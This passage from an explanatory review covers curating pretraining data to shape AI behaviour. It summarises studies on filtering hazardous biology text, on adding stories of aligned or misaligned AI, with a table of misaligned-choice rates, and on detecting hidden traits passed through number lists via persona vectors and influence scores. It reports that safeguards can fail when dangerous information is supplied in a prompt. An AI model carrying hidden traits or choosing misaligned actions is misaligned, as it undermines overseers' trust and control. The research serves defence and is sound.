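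The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. On questions without multiple-choice options that could give hints, the filtered models did no better than chance on the targeted biology. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline. The team then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected only by later safety training.

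The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. A further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of such material blocked this. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

The filter succeeded because a model can't easily learn a specialised fact from documents that don't contain it. A curator could also accept losing many harmless documents to be safe. Neither advantage helps when a model picks up a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

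### Text about how AI behaves

Removing text is less effective when curators want to change a disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave partly from reading about AI systems that do. They trained four models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, each on different pretraining data. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they added AI-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

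The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when given two options. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Situations in the extra documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
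| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference persisted after later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one after later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later. If so, a curator who removed those stories for their content would have misjudged their effect.

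These were small models answering two-option questions, and the team had the resources for only one training run per dataset. Adding good examples also lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points and didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

### Judging the effect instead of the content

A text's effect on a model's behaviour and its usefulness for training can't be judged from its content alone. For example, training on the same numbers can pass on a preference to one model but not to another.

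Some methods therefore use the learner itself. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, which are directions in a model's activations associated with traits such as sycophancy. To screen a dataset, curators run each example x through the model, record its activations h(x), and calculate how far they point in the trait's direction v:

score(x) = h(x)·v / ‖v‖

They can then rank the examples and inspect or remove the highest-scoring ones. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that this takes less computation than influence scores but doesn't estimate what training on each example would do.

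Blank and colleagues' results suggest that activation directions can reveal a trait that readers miss. Adding the right vector helped a model predict number lists that didn't mention the trait. But this tests a whole dataset for a suspected trait, and doesn't show that a projection score could identify which individual lists to remove.

Weckbecker and colleagues used influence scores to choose which data to remove, testing three models with three animals each. In a Qwen model, removing the highest-scoring lists could push the student's preference for dogs below that of the untrained model. In an OLMo model, ranking whole lists was no better than noise for most animals. Scoring single tokens was more reliable. The best token method marked the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers, but it requires building those other teachers.

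These tests all start with a trait the curators already suspect. Egan and colleagues look for an unknown one by fine-tuning copies of a base model on several datasets from the same teacher. A hidden trait should change every copy in roughly the same way, while the skills taught should vary between datasets. Their method favours directions in which the average change is large compared with its variance across the copies.

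Suppose three copies move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the trait's direction, and by 14, 2 and 2 in the direction of some skill. The skill has a larger average change than the trait (6 compared with 1), but also a larger variance (32 compared with about 0.007). Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.19 for the skill and 150 for the trait.

The researchers then amplify the direction they found and read what the model writes. In their experiments with animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which made the trait easy to recognise. However, the method always returns a direction, even if there is no hidden trait. It also assumes that none of the tasks need the trait and that the teacher passes it on consistently.

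Gisler and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for unwanted traits. Curators could do this even if nothing in the text looked suspicious. This precaution would not have caught the preference for elephants, because no model wrote the random numbers.
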